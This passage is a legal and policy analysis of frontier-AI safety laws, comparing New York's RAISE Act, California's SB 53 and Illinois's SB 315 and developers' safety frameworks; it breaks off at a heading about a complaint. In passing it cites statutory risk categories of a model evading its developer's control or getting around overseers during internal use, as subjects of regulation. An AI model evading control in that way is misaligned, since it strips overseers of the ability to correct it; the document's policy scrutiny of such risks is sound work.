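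The bill did not define "unreasonable" or authorize any agency to write rules on its meaning. SB 1047 listed factors for courts to consider when judging reasonable care, but the New York bill had no such list for unreasonable risk, and it did not make reasonable care a defense. A New York court would probably have borrowed the Restatement's definition, which favors careful developers, but the bill did not require it to.

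The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one, depending on severity, as well as an injunction. Unlike the civil penalties in SB 1047's final version, these did not require harm or an imminent threat, so the state could have sought a fine as soon as a company released a model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Victims could not have sued under the Act, but it did not affect their rights under other laws.

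### Critical harm and other people's crimes

The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" and doing something that would be a sufficiently serious crime if a person did it. This definition would not have covered an attack in which a hacker used a model step by step to bring down a power grid, whereas SB 1047 had covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure regardless of who directed them.

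In most of the weapons cases that worry people, somebody other than the developer commits the crime. The bill counted harm by such an "intervening human actor" only if it met three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing the harm about;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

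The first two conditions come from the tort rules on intervening causes. The third resembles the product liability question of whether the manufacturer could have sold a safer design. In a lawsuit after an accident, a court knows who the criminal was and what he did. The ban applied before any accident, so a court would have had to ask the same questions about an attack that had not happened.

The phrase "probable consequence" could have caused particular trouble in cases of misuse. A developer may foresee that some user will try to build a weapon, but a successful mass-casualty attack is hardly ever probable. If a court had read "probable" literally, the ban would have excluded almost all risks of misuse, leaving little besides models acting alone. A court would more likely have asked whether this kind of misuse was foreseeable, because the literal reading would have left the part of the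 definition about weapons with very little effect.

The third condition restored much of the reasonable care standard. A developer that had done everything reasonable to stop misuse could argue that any remaining harm was not preventable, and so was not "critical harm". If the developer had published its model's weights, the state could reply that it could have kept the model on its own servers, which is a security measure. The state's case would be weaker against a developer that had kept the weights private and used the best safeguards available, because declining to release a model is not obviously a "design", a "measure" or a "protocol". A careful developer therefore had a better defense against New York's ban than subdivision 2 alone suggests. The defense did not cover harm that a model did by itself, because the clause applied only to human actors.

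### What the ban did not say, and what lawmakers had already cut

Under subdivision 2, a court would have decided whether a model's risk was unreasonable, with the company's tests as evidence. Some descriptions instead make the ban depend on the developer's own judgment. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reported that the bill prohibited releasing a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from October 2025, said that the ban applied if a company's own tests found such a risk. Subdivision 2 contains no such condition, which would have let a company avoid the ban by not testing. The mistake may come from the requirement that the developer's protocol describe how it would test for an unreasonable risk.

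Another common mistake is to say that the bill required outside audits. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) both listed them among the duties in the June text. The version that Bores introduced, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did include the audit, but lawmakers removed it before passage. According to the legislative tracker Plural Policy (2025), the Assembly's bill was reprinted with amendments on May 16 and June 9. The wording of the ban stayed the same in both printings, though much of the text around it changed.

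| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deployment | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The same words |
| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Employees who report dangers | Protection against retaliation | None |
| Contracts that shift liability to users | Void | No provision |
| Harm by another person | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if it meets the three conditions on causation |
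| Models acting alone | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" |
| Highest penalty, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of the developer's total computing cost for frontier models | $10 million and $30 million |

The change in penalties favored the biggest companies. For a developer that had spent $200 million on training, the maximum penalties were the same in both versions. A developer that had spent $1 billion faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March text, but up to $10 million under the June text.

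Without the audit, the ban would have been harder to enforce, because the state would have had one fewer way to learn that a model was dangerous. Under the final text, the Attorney General could ask for a nearly complete copy of the protocol, but the bill did not expressly give her access to the test results that developers had to keep. She would have had to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers without special protection, or what she could obtain through an investigation or a lawsuit.

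Opponents did not always keep up with the changes either. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, urged a veto partly because the bill would "eliminate the legal protections" that developers use to manage liability for what others do. This objection seems to refer to the clause on contracts, which was no longer in the bill by then.

### The case for the ban

Bores told Transformer that he wrote the bill because AI companies had not lived up to the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He said they were skipping checks and releasing models without public safety documents. He thought that companies facing quarterly targets or trying to impress investors have a strong incentive to take shortcuts, and that government should set a minimum standard for everyone. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared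 the bill to the rules that require seat belts and airbags in cars. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores responded to the worry that companies would leave the state by saying that Wall Street had stayed in New York after the state regulated its cybersecurity.

The sponsors hardly ever defended the ban itself. Gounardes' release on the day the bill passed listed the penalties and the duties to publish protocols and disclose incidents, but not the ban. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, Bores and Gounardes wrote that their bill "holds companies to their own commitments". In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), parents told the governor that the bill relied on transparency "rather than prescriptive mandates". Emphasizing transparency was presumably good politics, since California's governor had just signed a transparency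 law, but it left few public arguments for the bill's strictest provision.

The argument about shortcuts supports a ban better than disclosure. Suppose two companies have models that give substantial help with weapons, and one holds its model back and loses customers to the other. A duty to publish test results may embarrass the other company, but it can keep selling. A ban stops both, so the cautious company no longer loses customers by holding back. The journalist Issie Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, identified the same gap in the text Hochul later proposed, which did not prevent a company from releasing a model that had failed its own safety tests.

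A skeptic could reply that missing safety documents are a failure of disclosure, which a disclosure law deals with. Bores' examples did not show that any company had released a model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but it would be a mistake to wait for an example of a harm this large. The comparison with seat belts is weaker, because car manufacturers know what a seat belt is and can check that they have installed one, whereas the RAISE Act did not tell developers which safeguards would be enough.

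### The case against it

Hedger (2025) sent *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* to the governor on behalf of NetChoice five days after the bill passed. He called the bill's standards "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with almost unlimited uses, quoting "unreasonable risk" as the first example. He also said that developers would be liable for other people's "unforeseen, creative misuses", which is wrong because the bill excluded misuse that was not reasonably foreseeable. The AI Alliance (2025) noticed that exclusion but complained that it rested on "untested concepts" such as whether a developer could foresee and prevent harm. Courts have long tested those concepts in negligence cases, but they have not applied them to frontier models.

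These letters still contain a serious objection. A company might estimate that, with all its safeguards in place, its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack. If the attack would kill 100 people, the expected toll is one death in a hundred years, and the benefits of a widely used model could easily outweigh that. If it would kill a million, the expected toll is 100 deaths every year. Both attacks are critical harms under the bill. The company would also need to know whether to count the benefits of the whole model or only those lost by removing the dangerous knowledge. The bill didn't specify this, and the company would have had to decide before it knew how a court would rule.

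Supporters could answer that negligence law and the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard also work without a numerical threshold, and that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough for one to help. But negligence law got its detail from thousands of cases. With only a handful of AI developers and perhaps one lawsuit in several years, judges would have built up guidance slowly. A list of factors, or an agency with power to issue guidance, would have answered much of the objection while keeping the ban.

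The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* objected that the Attorney General would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society, who was not campaigning against the bill, also told Transformer that much would depend on how she interpreted "reasonable", though he noted that many laws have this problem. Her discretion was real but narrower than the foundation suggested. A judge would decide any case she brought, but she would choose which company to sue and when. A $10 million penalty is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training, but a request for an injunction in the week of a product launch could be expensive even if the court eventually refused it.

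A large open model that offers little help with weapons would have remained legal, so the AI Alliance exaggerated when it warned that the bill would amount to "a de facto ban" on large open releases in New York. But the ban would have restricted open models more than others, because a developer that has published the weights can no longer monitor users, add a filter or withdraw the model. Whether this is a flaw depends on how much the model helps with weapons. If it would make a mass-casualty weapon much easier to build, the developer's inability to withdraw it is a good reason to stop the release.

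Other objections had little to do with the ban. In a joint letter from the R Street Institute (2025), trade associations and policy groups wanted lawmakers to target specific misuse instead of regulating models in advance. Hedger argued that requiring companies to describe the dangers of their products violates the First Amendment. That was an objection to the disclosure duties, which remained after the negotiations that removed the ban.

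### Hochul's rewrite

By custom, New York lawmakers do not send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, so Governor Kathy Hochul could leave the RAISE Act waiting for nearly six months. A governor who negotiates changes to a bill, known as a chapter amendment, signs the original first and relies on lawmakers to pass the changes afterwards. According to MultiState, no law requires them to, but no legislature has yet broken such a deal. Hochul had sought changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors.

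On December 9, Hochul sent lawmakers her proposal. According to Lapowsky's two sources, it struck out the entire RAISE Act, including the ban, and replaced it with the language of California's SB 53 almost verbatim. Bloomberg Government saw the document two days later and also found that it closely mirrored the California law (*NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers did not accept the replacement.

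Hochul and legislators reached a deal in time for her to sign the bill on December 19. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators accepted California's text as the base and improved parts of it. They restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed, and obtained a new state office to oversee the law. They did not restore the ban, or the threshold based on computing costs that would have covered developers with little revenue. The ban was probably left out because it had no counterpart in California's text, whereas legislators could strengthen the reporting rules by editing provisions already there.

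Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was not the ceiling on AI safety. Both claims are defensible when New York's law is compared with California's. But the bill they had passed in June was considerably stronger on when a model is too dangerous to release.

The text Hochul first signed still contained the ban. The replacement bill, the New York State Assembly's version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article and substituted duties to publish and report. Lawmakers introduced the replacement on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Braidwood's *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that enforcement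 starts in January 2027 and that the new maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, eight days before the amendment. Unless the repeal was retroactive, the ban may have been formally in effect for about a week. This had no practical importance because the ban's replacement had already been agreed.

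The new bill's findings keep part of the older standard, stating that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Findings explain a law's purpose but do not create a duty that the Attorney General can enforce. The amendment also gave the new office power to make rules. The office could have issued guidance on what "unreasonable" meant, but the bill that created it also removed the word.

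### Hochul's reasons and the lobbying

In her signing message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed with the legislature on "certain clarifications". The lack of specificity is a fair criticism of the ban, but it does not explain much else that she tried to change, since 72 hours, $100 million in computing costs and a $10 million penalty are all specific. Deleting the ban also does not clarify it, and if the problem was that nobody could tell what "unreasonable" meant, she could have proposed a definition.

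Others defended the result as a way to keep state laws consistent. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also saw New York's harmonization with existing rules as a strength of the law. The desire for consistency explains the ban's removal better than Hochul's own message does. Developers usually release a model nationwide at once, so a ban in New York could have delayed a release everywhere, while a second set of similar disclosures adds relatively little burden.

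Lobbying is another possible explanation. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York during 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. In the week of Hochul's proposal, Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began running an advertisement against Bores, a candidate for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor. David Dayen of *The American Prospect* reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul.

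Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions. Money also came from both sides, since Bores himself had held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. The proposal did not simply follow the industry's wishes, either. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, though Dayen reported that the group wanted the bill to look more like SB 53. The companies and investors who opposed the bill had access to the governor and got much of what they asked for. But a source's guess about her fears is poor evidence that those fears caused her decision, and none of these reports shows why she wanted to remove the ban in particular.

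## What does SB 53 require in place of a standard of care?

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, instead of imposing a duty of reasonable care or banning unreasonable risk. Senator Wiener wrote the bill after Newsom vetoed his SB 1047, and New York replaced its ban on unreasonable risk with text from SB 53.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control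 of its developer or user. The casualty threshold is lower than in the RAISE Act as passed, which required at least 100 casualties.

### The framework and its thresholds

A large frontier developer's framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
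- applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that its staff carry all this out;
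- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

The most important topic is thresholds, which are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the company decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to need safeguards. Section 22757.15 allows the state to penalize a company that fails to comply with its own framework.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will spend two weeks trying to break the safeguards of any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon before the model is released. With a competitor about to launch, the company releases such a model after three days of outside testing. It has broken the law, even if the safeguards are excellent and nobody gets hurt. Another company whose framework never mentioned outside experts could release an equally dangerous model without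 any outside testing and comply fully.

The company can also change its promise. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The new version may be weaker than the old one, and no official has to approve the justification. Because the company has 30 days to publish, it might cut the two weeks to three days on Monday, release its model on Tuesday and publish the change at the end of the month. The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published. The Act does not settle the point, but that seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by announcing afterwards that it had changed its framework.

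### Reports and false statements

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million, must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, the extent to which third parties took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models.

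Some of the most capable models stay inside the company for months. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. This provision does not itself require an assessment, so how often and how thoroughly a company assesses its internal models again depends on its framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

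SB 53's ban on false statements sets a standard that the developer does not write. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances".

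If a company announces that its model cannot help with weapons, and its executives believe this because they never read the test results, their good faith does not excuse them. A court would have to ask what a reasonable developer would have checked before making the announcement. This is close to the question in a negligence case, except that it concerns the company's public statement rather than its decision to release the model.

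### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't require a violation, so an employee who thinks her company's lawful framework is far too weak can tell the Attorney General and remain protected, even though the Attorney General may have no violation to charge.

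If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way anyway. This reverses the burden of proof, as British safety law does, but the company only has to justify how it treated the employee and never has to prove that its model was safe enough.

Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework, even without harm or an imminent threat. But $1 million is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty section also does not mention injunctions, which SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed both allowed.

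The same section applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report, or lies about its model's risks, violates the Act but faces no civil penalty under it.

### Is there any minimum?

No provision of SB 53 forbids the release of a dangerous model. The closest one covers the review of assessments and safeguards before deployment, but it only requires a company to describe how it conducts that review. A company could find that its model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus, publish an accurate summary of the finding, and still release the model if its framework allows it.

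The Act is less clear about whether the framework itself must meet a minimum. It defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document stating that the company sets no thresholds and uses no safeguards would arguably not fit that definition, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant document". Courts must also interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. A framework therefore probably needs some threshold, some safeguards and some process for applying them. The Act does not specify how strict they must be, so a company could choose a threshold that no model is likely to reach for years.

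SB 53's approach is close to what Anthropic proposed for SB 1047, but Anthropic's proposal also included liability after a catastrophe, to deter developers from writing poor protocols. SB 53 omits that liability and leaves victims with whatever rights they already had.

### What remains of negligence law

SB 53 still uses several terms from accident law, but none of them creates a duty to be careful. Foreseeability, for example, limits a negligence defendant's liability to dangers that a reasonable person would have anticipated. SB 53 uses it to limit the dangers that a developer has to plan for and report on.

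"Material" is a lower threshold than "unreasonable". A one-in-a-thousand chance of mass casualties is presumably material whatever the model's benefits, but it is unreasonable only if the benefits and the cost of further safeguards do not justify it. The lower threshold places little burden on developers, because they must describe what they do about a material risk, whereas New York's ban would have required them to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable one.

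The clearest remnant of a reasonable care standard in SB 53 is in the legislature's findings. Section 1(p) states that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Due care is another name for reasonable care, and the scale of the foreseeable risks corresponds to P × L in the Hand formula. The finding leaves out B, the burden of precautions. California's legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, "but" that safety would depend partly on due care. New York's amended Act has almost the same finding, with "and" in place of "but". California's wording is closer to an admission that transparency is not enough.

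The finding suggests that California's legislature did not regard a published framework as a developer's whole responsibility. Section 5(c) supports this reading because it preserves all the duties developers have under other laws, including negligence law, so publication is an additional duty. Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would instead let publication replace the duty of care. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

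### Why California chose disclosure

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked a group of academics what to do instead. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and SB 53's findings cite it and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Because companies know much more about their models than the state does, and the evidence about catastrophic risks is incomplete, the state should begin by getting information from the companies and creating ways to check it. The report cited the tobacco industry as a warning, since manufacturers knew from their own research that smoking was dangerous while the public debate went on without that research.

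This is a reasonable argument for requiring disclosure, but a weaker one against also setting a standard of care. A legislature can require reasonable care without knowing which safeguards work, because a court judges the developer by what was known when it acted. The argument is stronger against detailed technical rules, which a legislature could easily get wrong.

SB 53 also relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. The report listed third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information-sharing among the key instruments for increasing transparency. SB 53's finding on the subject includes the last two but omits the first. A framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls "a self-described policy commitment rather than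 an affirmative audit mandate".

The bill's modest demands made it easier to pass and sign. A legislative committee's analysis called the bill light-touch. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom, in his signing statement, presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

Yet Newsom's objection that SB 1047 singled out the largest models also applies to SB 53. The new law defines frontier models by computing power, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may need "additional legislation." Newsom probably found it easier to accept leaving out smaller models in a law that mostly required companies to publish documents.

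### The case against a law that permits weak frameworks

The main objection to SB 53 is that a developer can comply with the Act even if its framework is poor. The Act may even give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises two weeks of outside testing and completes only thirteen days risks a penalty, while a violation is much harder to prove against a company that promises "appropriate testing". A cautious lawyer would therefore advise developers to promise less. Under SB 1047, a court could have countered this incentive by considering the quality of the protocol, but SB 53 doesn't ask courts to assess that quality.

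Supporters can reply that disclosure is a first step that produces evidence for better standards later. Once the frameworks are public, researchers and journalists can compare them, and a company with an unusually high threshold has to defend it. Incident reports show which safeguards fail. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature an annual summary of incidents, and the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers. A standard written in 2028 could draw on several years of experience that nobody had when the legislature debated SB 1047.

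The quality of that evidence will depend on what companies disclose. They publish summaries of their tests and may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The incident reports are confidential, and the annual summary combines them anonymously. Researchers will learn a good deal about companies' promises but less about how dangerous the models are. The reply also depends on a legislature acting on the evidence before a catastrophe, which a disclosure law cannot guarantee.

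The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create federal oversight of frontier models. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. SB 53 has no such minimum requirements, although the strictness of the federal ones would depend on the official who wrote them.

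### How New York and Illinois changed the model

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics, with small differences in wording.

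| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
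| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each topic, may make a practical difference. A company can describe its approach to thresholds by writing that it consults experts and weighs the evidence, but to describe in detail how it handles them, it would have to name the thresholds and explain how it tests for them. A detailed framework contains more promises that an official can check, so the company is less able to protect itself with vague language. The developer still chooses the thresholds,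 and a detailed account of a lax policy is lawful in New York too.

New York's deadline for incident reports is also harder to postpone. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so it cannot delay its report by leaving an internal investigation unfinished. California's 15 days start from "discovering" the incident, which a company might interpret as the point when its investigation ends.

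A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the amended Act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. The Act's examples all concern information, such as details about an incident after it has happened. The office could probably require a more informative framework, but it would have a weak legal basis for dictating a lower threshold for biological risk.

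The amended Act contains one ban on deployment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement giving its owners, addresses and contacts, and has paid its share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The ban applies even if the model is harmless, and a developer that has filed and paid may release a dangerous model if its own framework permits it. Illinois has a similar rule.

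Illinois otherwise stayed closer to California. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) returns to the word "approaches" and keeps the whistleblower protections that New York left out. It has no legislative findings, so it drops the reference to due care, but it keeps the phrase "foreseeable and material risk."

Levi and colleagues describe the three laws as an emerging patchwork, while DLA Piper (2026) describes them as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency. DLA Piper's description fits the framework requirement better, because a company that has written a detailed framework for New York can use most of it in the other two states.

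### What an auditor can test

The annual audit is Illinois's main addition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. From January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party for the audit that has experience using experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors.

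The audit covers only section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor does not have to examine the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Latham & Watkins describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the Act.

An auditor of the company that promised two weeks of outside testing would first check that its framework addresses all ten topics. She would then ask for the contract with the outside experts, the dates they worked, their findings and the release approval. If the experts had only three days, these records should show it, and she would report a material deviation along with the company's reasons. The Attorney General could use her report as a lead, because a breach of the framework is itself a violation.

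The ban on false statements requires the auditor to look more closely at the substance of the company's claims. She has a right to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, and to anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, so she can compare the public summary of the tests with the results. If the company has announced that its model gives no meaningful help with weapons, she has to judge what the tests show about the model to decide whether that statement is materially misleading. The company cannot change this part of the standard by rewriting its framework.

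The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough power to do so. If the sales department can overrule the head of safety, the company might get a critical report even if it fully followed its framework.

The auditor cannot reject the thresholds in the company's framework. Suppose the framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon, and the company's new model helps with nine steps out of ten. If the company followed its framework and described the results honestly, she has to report that it substantially complied, however alarming she finds the model. Her recommendations under the Act cover how the company can improve its compliance, but not where the threshold should be. SB 1047's auditor would have had a broader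 task, because the requirements to audit included the duty to take reasonable care.

Vague promises are harder to classify. If a framework commits the company to "appropriate safeguards", an auditor could accept any safeguards the company chose and justified. She could also ask what a competent developer would consider appropriate, which would reintroduce something close to reasonable care through the company's own wording. The Act requires her to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but these come mostly from fields where auditors have a settled external standard to apply. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The first few firms to do this work will considerably influence which reading prevails.

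The company has 30 days to publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of her report, and it may forbid her to copy documents or take notes away. The Attorney General also gets a redacted copy, but could have requested the full report under SB 1047. If the redactions remove the test results, the Attorney General will know whether the auditor thought the company kept its promises, but will find it hard to judge whether she was right.

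## What have developers had to do under the transparency laws?

Of the three states' laws, only California's has a framework duty in force, as of January 1, 2026. The state can hold a company only to the thresholds the company set for itself, so how much the law requires of each company depends largely on what it wrote in its framework.

### How much risk do the frameworks accept?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI will release one only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. A "Critical" model could create new ways of causing severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above SB 53's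 threshold for catastrophic risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company must accept the argument before the model's general release.

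Meta's February 2025 framework starts from particular disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a model would significantly help someone cause one, Meta will not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. If a model would enable a disaster that nobody could otherwise cause, and Meta cannot reduce that risk, Meta will stop developing it.

None of the three frameworks uses a legal test. "Acceptable" and "sufficiently," like "unreasonable" in New York's ban, leave open how much risk is too much. A judge would have decided that under New York's ban, whereas each company decides it under its own framework. None of the frameworks comes close to the British ALARP duty, under which a company would have to adopt every further safeguard unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. OpenAI can stop adding safeguards once it considers the risk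 sufficiently minimized, even if another would cost little.

Lawmakers knew SB 53 would allow this. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The Attorney General can check whether Google DeepMind's governance body approved a safety case before a release, but SB 53 gives him no basis to argue that the body should have rejected it.

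Reaching a safety threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had hit a critical safety threshold. The company began releasing it to selected customers the next month. OpenAI's framework permits this if the safeguards are strong enough, and the company itself judges whether they are.

### When a company withdraws a promise

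A duty to follow one's own framework is limited because a developer can change the framework, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

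If the old promise to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty against Anthropic for carrying on without adequate safeguards while the promise stood. But Anthropic could have removed the promise, published the change with a justification, and then carried on lawfully. SB 53 would have prohibited it from making the change in secret or telling the public that it would still pause.

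SB 53 probably did not cover the promise. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the California law, and described the RSP as its voluntary policy. The law therefore probably doesn't require Anthropic to keep promises that appear only in the RSP. Other companies could also put their ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and their safer ones in the legal document. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both documents, since it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

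In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, the policy group ARI objects that developers can revise their safety commitments "at will". That is slightly too strong for California, where developers have to publish a justification for changes. ARI proposes that government examiners check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets a federal minimum, which regulators could raise but not lower. Every framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. Under that rule, Anthropic could have rewritten its pause condition but would still have needed one.

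### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

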